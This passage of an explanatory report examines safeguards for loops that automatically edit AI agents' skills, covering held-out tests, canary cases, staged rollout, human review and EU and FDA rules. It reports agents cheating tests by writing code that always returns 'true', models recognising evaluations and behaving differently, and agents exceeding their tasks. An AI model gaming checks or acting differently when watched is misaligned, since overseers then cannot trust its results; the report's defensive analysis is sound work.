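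4. A frozen held-out set. Before the first round, the orchestrator splits the test cases once, with the same proportion of passes and failures in each part. The other roles see only training cases. The orchestrator reads the overall held-out score but not which cases failed, and it records a warning if the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't.
5. Canary cases. These are test cases that no honest agent can pass. A perfect score is therefore a sign of cheating or a leak, and it triggers an audit before anyone relies on the result.

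The shop could make a canary by requiring the agent to quote a reference number that appears nowhere in the chat or the order records. If the agent quotes it, the expected answers must have leaked. This works even if nobody has thought of how they could leak. A canary is less useful against edits that merely please the judge, because the agent doesn't need the answers for that. An agent could also fail the canary on purpose, although Wahi has not seen this happen.

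The sandbox had no file tools, but one prompt began with an instruction to read a reference file. In four cases the agent kept trying until it ran out of time. Adding an exception at the end of the section fixed two of these cases. Moving the exception to the top and stating that it took priority fixed all four. If a loop adds corrections to the end of a skill, the agent may therefore still follow the older instruction above them.

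### What the checks stopped

Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversions in about fifty rounds of editing across ten test suites.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

This total probably overstates how much harm the automatic checks prevented. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one. An early prototype had promoted the placeholder case and a human audit had caught it, so it's odd to count it as a success for the automatic checks. Six of the remaining 10 events are the harmful edits that the Teacher had approved, so rerunning the tests seems to have been the most valuable check.

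None of the checks fired in the run on the largest suite. Wahi compares them to insurance, which seems fair. But no experiment compared the loop with one that lacked the checks, so we don't know how many of the rejected edits would have done lasting damage.

### One edit to the refund skill

Suppose the shop uses PROCTOR's checks when its refund period changes to 60 days (the figures are invented). It has 120 test chats, 96 for training and 24 held out, plus one canary. Employees first update the expected answers to match the new policy, because otherwise the loop would reject the correct edit. The old skill now passes 84 of the 96 training chats and 21 of the 24 held-out ones.

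1. The critic reads the 12 failed training chats. In eight of them, the agent refused a refund between day 31 and day 60, so the critic reports that the refund period is out of date.
2. The optimizer changes "30" to "60". It also adds a line telling the agent to look up the current policy on the web, and an example based on one of the failed chats.
3. The mechanical checks reject the draft because of the instruction to browse. The optimizer removes it, and the new draft passes.
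4. The Teacher finds that the example repeats a long sentence from a training chat and includes the customer's order number. The agent might learn to recognise that one chat rather than apply the policy. The optimizer replaces it with an invented example that explains how to count the days, and the draft goes through the mechanical checks again.
5. The orchestrator applies the edit and reruns the training chats. All eight refusals are fixed, but two other chats now fail because the rewritten skill no longer asks for a photo. The score is 90 out of 96.
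6. The optimizer restores the request for a photo. After passing the earlier checks again, the skill passes 92 training chats and 23 held-out ones. The agent still fails the canary, as it should.

PROCTOR would have kept the edit at step 5, because the total rose from 84 to 90. It sends new failures back for repair only when the total falls. The shop needs a stricter rule, such as a list of chats that must pass every time, because paying for undamaged kettles could cost more than the eight wrong refusals.

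The Teacher also has to consider where the number 60 came from. Wahi distinguishes between rules based on particular cases and rules based on the domain, which would still be right if someone replaced every test case. If 60 comes from the shop's written policy, the edit is sound. If the optimizer chose 60 because the latest failed chat was on day 58, it is a guess that happens to be right. The text of the edit is the same in both cases, so the Teacher needs to see the policy as well as the edit.

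The shop would have to adapt the mechanical checks too. Wahi's agents analyse text without tools, so a ban on instructions to call other services makes sense. A support agent has to call the payment function to issue a refund, so its check should instead compare the tools named in the edit with a list of those the refund skill may use.

### Staged release and rollback

Even an edit that passes every test shouldn't reach all customers at once. The shop could use the new skill in a random 5% of refund chats and compare them with the rest. Both groups use the same model and contain a similar mix of customers, so a large difference in escalations, complaints or average payment would probably be due to the edit.

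If the shop handles 2,000 refund chats a week, 100 of them would use the new skill in the first week. A fault that affects one chat in 50 has an 87% chance of occurring at least once in those 100 chats (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A fault that affects one in 1,000 has about a 10% chance. Staged release therefore limits the damage from common faults but can easily miss rare ones.

A gradual rollout also prolongs the harm when the old version is known to be wrong. While 95% of customers still get the old skill, the agent keeps refusing them valid refunds between day 31 and day 60. For an urgent repair like this, it makes sense to start with a larger share of customers and move to the next stage after a day or two.

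The case for staged release is similar for whole models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A bad refund skill is much less dangerous than a bad model, but live use can reveal faults in either that the tests missed.

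If the new skill causes trouble, the shop needs to know what changed and why. Karten and colleagues' system records what prompted each edit and its intended effect, and keeps earlier versions so that people can undo the edit. For the refund skill, the record might list the eight wrong refusals as the trigger and fewer refusals between day 31 and day 60 as the intended effect. A program can check a week later whether those refusals have fallen. An edit that had no effect is a good candidate for removal, even if it did no harm.

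Rollback is simple if nothing else has changed. But if the loop has since shortened the system prompt because the new skill covers the same point, restoring the old skill creates a combination that nobody has tested. The shop can avoid this by saving the versions of all components that ran together and restoring the whole set.

A rollback can leave two other problems. The agent may have saved notes while using the faulty skill, and these can affect later chats, so the shop should find them by date and review them. In this case, the previous version contains the 30-day error, so it may be better to send the affected refunds to employees until a corrected skill is ready than to restore that version.

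### What the tests can miss

The best evidence that PROCTOR's improvements carry over to new cases comes from its largest suite, which has 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. Optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The similarity is less impressive when the gains are counted in cases, since training had nine more passes and the held-out set had only two more. One pass fewer would have made the held-out gain 5.3 points, and one more would have made it 15.8. If only two held-out results changed, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, both would improve by chance one time in four. The gain may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

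Wahi has less evidence from the other held-out sets, which contain four to eight cases each. Seven of the ten suites had no held-out set, because suites with fewer than 20 cases don't get one.

Small test sets are poor at detecting harm as well as improvement. If an edit makes the agent mishandle one chat in ten, there is a 53% chance that six held-out chats will contain no example of the fault (0.9⁶). With 19 chats, the chance is 14%. The shop would need about 300 test chats to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one chat in 100. It could collect that many, but someone would have to decide the right answer for each.

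#### Using the same tests again

PROCTOR freezes its held-out set for one run of the loop and doesn't use the held-out score to decide which edits to accept. These sensible precautions may not be enough for a company that starts a new run every month. If each run splits the same test chats afresh, chats that shaped an edit in March can be held out in April, and the April score will be too high. The company should keep the same held-out chats hidden across runs, or replace them regularly.

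Xu's loop avoids part of this problem by using 60 new training tasks in each of its first five rounds. A shop with plenty of traffic could likewise test each month's edits on that month's chats, which also reflect current products and policies. Their main disadvantage is the cost of labelling, so a mix of new chats and a permanent list of essential cases is probably more practical.

#### Harms that no test covers

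A larger test set doesn't help if it leaves out the kind of task an edit breaks. After the first five rounds, Xu continued two of the loops on a new type of work. To keep earlier skills from getting worse, each update also received results from 20 old tasks, spread evenly over five benchmarks. In the last update, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 benchmark tasks impossible to complete. None of the old tasks in that update belonged to this category. The GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38.

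The 20 tasks were spread over five benchmarks, so only about four came from GAIA2, and the gap isn't surprising. The shop could have a similar gap if none of its refund tests mentioned an injury. An edit could then delete the instruction to refer injuries to an employee, and every test would still pass. One remedy is to write at least one test for each guardrail, even for rare situations. For the most serious harms, the shop should also enforce the restriction in software that the loop can't edit.

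Mechanical checks have a similar weakness, since they catch only what their programmers thought of. PROCTOR's scan for forbidden tool use looks for known phrases, and Wahi acknowledges that an edit could cause the same behaviour in different words. Access controls are stronger here because an agent without a browser can't follow an instruction to use one, however the edit words it.

### When a model recognises the test

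Test results can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, discusses this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A company therefore can't assume that its tests look real to the agent, though the model didn't necessarily change its behaviour in all of those runs.

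OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that tests can understate how well models behave in live use, as well as overstate it, which is the more obvious fear. It compares how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

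The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, probably because they mistook the genuine warning for a trick and ignored it. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and six models is a small sample.

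The same mistake could mislead the shop's loop. If the agent suspects that a chat is a fraud test, it might refuse a valid refund that it would grant to a real customer. The optimizer would respond to the failed chat by loosening the refund skill, and the agent could then grant refunds too readily in live use. The score would improve, and neither the Teacher nor a held-out set of similar tests would reveal the problem.

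Test isolation makes this harder to avoid. The shop can't let a test issue real refunds, so it needs a simulated payment function and order database. OpenAI notes that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool replies and artificial data. According to Infobae, this can happen even in simulations based on real conversations. An order with a delivery date earlier than its dispatch date could be enough for a model to recognise the test. A replacement model may also recognise test chats that the previous one didn't, so the shop should recheck its tests when it changes models.

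The tests are still useful for comparisons. OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in production too. It's less certain that this holds for two versions of one skill, but the shop can check by comparing its test results with those from the staged release. If the agent refuses 12% of valid refunds in tests but only 4% in live chats, the shop should repair the tests before it lets the loop change the skill.

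## Which changes should a person approve, and who is accountable?

Automatic checks miss some harmful edits, so a company has to decide when a person should review them. Some companies have a person review every edit to a skill, while others have stopped reviewing code. Most of the evidence supports having people review only some changes, because they review badly when they have too much to approve.

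### The case for approving everything

A mistake in a skill can affect every customer until someone finds it, whereas an agent's mistake in one chat affects only that customer. Warp tells teams to review every proposed change to a skill, because a bad change that goes live unnoticed creates more work than it saves. AskALCF's developers also have a person review drafted documentation pages before they reach the live system.

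The argument for human approval is strongest for work that no test can check. Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts* describes Buzz, an agent that drafts replies to social media posts about the company. Warp can't publish a batch of replies and wait to see whether people trust it less, so employees mark each draft with the action they took, and once a day Buzz proposes changes to its own skills.

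In its first attempts at this, Buzz often drew the wrong lesson. If an employee said that a reply sounded like marketing, Buzz would add a rule against mentioning prices in the first sentence, when the lesson was to show sympathy to an annoyed user before trying to sell anything. A person can see this mistake by reading the edit, but a test on similar posts might pass either version.

### The case for automatic checks alone

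*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. At first, the agents cheated on narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team then wrote scenarios, which describe how a customer would use the software from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase so the agents couldn't rewrite them. A model estimates what share of runs would satisfy the customer.

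Because these runs use copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs, the team can try thousands of scenarios an hour, more than any human reviewer could cover. The scenarios include failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the real services.

Another argument against requiring human review is that it slows work down. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a small OpenAI team merged about 1,500 agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes) in five months. Each engineer averaged 3.5 a day, which would take 70 minutes to review at 20 minutes per request. Human review was optional, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

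That is a good argument where it's true. OpenAI's product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, who could presumably put up with a bug for an afternoon. A wrong payment to a customer is harder to correct. Lopopolo also says that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible for a team that produces few changes, and that nobody yet knows how well such a codebase stays coherent over years.

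StrongDM's approach depends heavily on its measurements. Its satisfaction score comes from a model, so it can contain the same errors as any other model judge's score. The shop can use a program to check whether a payment went through, but a model's score for whether a customer got a fair answer is much weaker grounds for removing the human reviewer.

### Sorting changes by harm and reversibility

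The remaining option is to reserve human review for edits that could do serious or lasting harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft took a similar position on agents' actions in its response to a US government consultation, saying that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, also recommends directing human input to where it matters most rather than trying to eliminate it.

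*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can decide which actions need a person's approval. One set of rules blocks actions that are never acceptable, a second approves low-risk ones, and the rest go to a person. The risk depends on how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone can undo it.

The shop could apply the same method to edits:

| Proposed edit | Harm if it is wrong | Can the shop undo the harm? | Who decides |
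|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the greeting | A slightly odd tone | Yes | Automatic tests |
| Change the refund period from 30 to 60 days | Wrong refusals or payments | Partly | Tests, plus a quick check against the written policy |
| Change the currency unit in the payment tool's description | Payments 100 times too large or too small | Often not | A person, after a careful review |
| Drop the request for a photo | Payments for undamaged goods | Rarely | The manager responsible for refunds |
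| Delete the rule about injuries | An injured customer gets no help | No | Nobody, because the loop may not make this edit |

The shop can restore the old text after any change in the table. The table therefore shows whether the shop can undo what the agent did while the new text was live.

The optimizer shouldn't decide which row its own edit belongs in, because it could label a risky edit as harmless to get it approved. Fixed rules are safer, such as sending every edit that affects payments to a person. The rules should also apply to combinations of recent edits, since two edits that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

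### How much time does review take?

In the worked example, an organisation with 200 components has 60 edits a month to review. This takes 2 hours a month at 2 minutes per edit, or 20 hours at 20 minutes per edit. Two minutes is enough to read a one-sentence change and the reason for it. In 20 minutes, a reviewer can also open the failed chats, check the policy and try the new version.

Twenty hours is manageable for one employee, but the load grows with the number of components. At the same rate, an organisation with 1,000 components would have 300 edits a month, and reviewing them carefully would take 100 hours, more than half of a full-time job.

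Review is worth the money if the harm it prevents would cost more than the reviewer. In the worked example, harmful edits cost $2,400 a month. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour (another invented figure), quick review costs $120 and must prevent 5% of that harm to break even, while careful review costs $1,200 and must prevent 50%.

Reviewing only the 15 riskiest edits, for 20 minutes each, costs $300, and preventing 12.5% of the harm is enough to cover that. This approach saves money only if the sorting rules put most of the harmful edits among those 15.

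### How well do people review?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether people approve requests out of habit. When the coding agent Claude Code asks users for permission to run a command, they approve 97% of the time. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does little to show that users approve out of habit.

Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

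The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real developer would. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because the automatic check is part of its product. The 89% figure doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands. Still, the testers refused so rarely that a company shouldn't count on a stream of approval requests to stop dangerous actions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

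Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command does, which could explain much of the difference. Users may also reject more plans because plans are less frequent and easier to understand. If so, the shop would do better to give its reviewer a short weekly list of edits, with reasons, than to interrupt that person for each edit.

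Reviewers also need to see what a change will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A line-by-line comparison of two versions of a skill also shows the change but not its effect, so the shop could add two or three test chats that end differently under the new version.

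Rules about which changes need a person's approval don't help if people approve whatever reaches them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. Under these rules, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task. Participants had approved 133 of them when the agent asked.

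A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that a type of edit is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may repeatedly approve edits out of fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Before the shop stops reviewing greeting edits, it should check the results of past edits as well as how often employees approved them.

#### Evidence from code review

Reviewing an edit to a skill is more like reviewing code than approving a single command. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

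People may be less strict in practice than they say. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and others, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, which is another reason to keep edits small.

Real projects review AI-written code unevenly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that when people did review AI-written code, they went through 11.8% more rounds than for human-written code.

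Agents can do some of this reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Five months earlier, the best result had been 47.7%, so any rule based on these figures will need regular revision. Agents did much worse on private company code, where they more often needed knowledge of the wider project to recognise a bug.

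Human reviewers were better than the agents at noticing problems that would make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. Using both therefore seems better than using either alone. Yang and colleagues support merging without human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and want an accountable person to make the final decision on all others.

An edit's description can mislead a reviewer. In one test, every model approved a faulty condition because the comments and description stated what the code was supposed to do. An optimizer's explanation of its edit could have the same effect on a person, so it's safer to read the failed chats and the new wording before the explanation.

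### Who answers for a shared skill?

Suppose the shop's chat, email and phone agents all use the refund skill, and an improvement loop has rewritten it. If the new version leads the agents to pay claims they shouldn't, the team behind each agent could reasonably say that it didn't write that version.

In *Building an internal agent*, software engineering executive Will Larson describes a company that keeps its prompts in shared Notion documents. The owners can edit them directly and, in most cases, so can anyone else at the company. When an agent posts a message or comment, it includes a link to the prompt behind it, so an employee who notices a mistake can find the faulty instruction in one click.

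Larson's team intended the owners to make most of the improvements, but more of them now come from responding to complaints in a chat channel and skimming each day's runs. Users are even less involved in improving skills. Because many workflows share the same skills, the central AI engineering team does most of the work on them, which Larson thinks may be inevitable.

A central team knows how to test a skill but may not know whether a 60-day refund is correct, so it would make sense for the shop to split the work. The manager who sets the refund policy would own the skill and be accountable for its instructions. The central team would be accountable for the loop, the tests and the rollback. The chat, email and phone teams would each supply test cases, since an edit that helps in chat could fail on the phone, where a customer can't send a photo.

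The owner also needs the power to reject an edit or switch off the loop for that skill. Otherwise, they would get the blame for changes they couldn't stop.

For work under nuclear quality standards, *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats the person who directs the agent as the author of the change, however much of it the agent wrote, and requires someone else to verify it. In an improvement loop, nobody directs each edit, so the nearest equivalent to that author is the person who approved the edit or, if it went live automatically, the person who decided that such edits need no approval.

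Naming an owner settles who has to act when something goes wrong, but not who is legally liable. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses who would be responsible if StrongDM's software failed because of an error in code that no person had seen. It might be the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Existing contracts offer little guidance, because they still use the same disclaimers as contracts for software that people wrote and checked.

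#### What a useful change record contains

Unclear ownership also slows review. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of practitioners named it as a reason to pause the review of AI-written changes, compared with 14.6% for human-written ones. A good record gives the reviewer answers before approval and helps the owner trace a fault afterwards.

For the change to the refund period, it could look like this:

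| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | "30 days" becomes "60 days", with the full old and new text |
| Reason | Links to eight chats in which the agent refused refunds between day 31 and day 60 |
| Authority | The current written refund policy |
| Written by | The optimizer's model and version, with any later human changes marked |
| Tests | Passes rose from 84 to 92 of 96 training chats, and from 21 to 23 of 24 held-out chats |
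| Owner and approver | The refunds manager, with the date of approval |
| Used by | The chat, email and phone agents |
| If it fails | Send affected refunds to employees, because the old version is also wrong |
| Follow-up | Count refusals between day 31 and day 60 after one week |

Each proposal in Warp's loop shows the feedback behind it, the principle to change and the exact edit, which covers the first two fields. The authority field matters because the right number is in the policy, and the failed chats show only that something is wrong.

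A label marking text as AI-written is much less informative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates the origin of a change from responsibility for it, and warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. The shop should also keep the optimizer's full log, because AI-written summaries of the logs in the nuclear software project shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions.

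### How do regulators treat systems that change after release?

If regulators had to inspect a product again after every edit, an improvement loop would be almost unusable, but a single inspection before release could soon be out of date. The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have both dealt with this by giving special treatment to changes that the maker planned in advance.

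#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and many systems in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements.

The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that meets two conditions:

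- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Suppose a company sells an agent that sorts job applications, and its assessment covers monthly rewording of the agent's skills within stated limits. An edit within those limits isn't a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, explicitly excludes planned changes from that category if the documentation describes them. If the loop changes the agent so that it rates current employees, the agent's purpose has changed, and the company would probably need a new assessment.

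A customer that runs its own improvement loop on a purchased system may also become accountable as its provider. Agent Liability EU, an online guide, explains that under Article 25 a company takes on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk system.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date don't have to meet the requirements until their design changes significantly.

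It's hard to say when a self-improving agent would reach that point because, as the law firm Cobalt notes, the Regulation doesn't explain how large a design change has to be. One corrected sentence presumably isn't enough, but hundreds of small edits over a year might be. A provider that relies on this exemption should therefore keep a record of every edit.

#### FDA change control plans

Many medical devices need FDA clearance or approval before they can be sold in the United States. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can also get permission for future changes by including a plan in the original application. The plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer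 can make those changes without a new application for each one.

For example, the maker of software that detects tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the update only if it misses no more tumours than the current version. Using the software to detect a different disease would probably be outside the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some changes still require a new application.

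The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance documents aren't legally enforceable. They are recommendations, so a device maker can propose another approach, but it still needs permission to sell the device.

Under such a plan, the FDA reviews the kinds of change and the tests for them rather than each edit. A company outside medicine could use the same idea for its improvement loop. The shop's plan might let the loop change greetings and correct product names after automatic tests, but require the refunds manager's approval for anything that affects payments.

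#### Which agents fall outside both regimes?

The shop's support agent isn't a medical device, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* doesn't list answering refund requests as a high-risk use. Most of the agents in the published examples, including Warp's coding agents and AskALCF's documentation assistant, probably fall outside both categories too. So neither set of rules on later changes would limit how often an improvement loop edits these agents.

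AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the EU didn't postpone the AI Act's transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people, so customers in the EU should know that they are talking to an AI. The Act also leaves consumer protection law in place. The shop must still pay any refund it owes a customer, even if a loop wrote the wrong number in a skill.

An agent can also move into a regulated area when its owner gives it new work. If the shop started using its support agent to screen job applicants, the agent could become a high-risk system, even if the change required adding only one skill.
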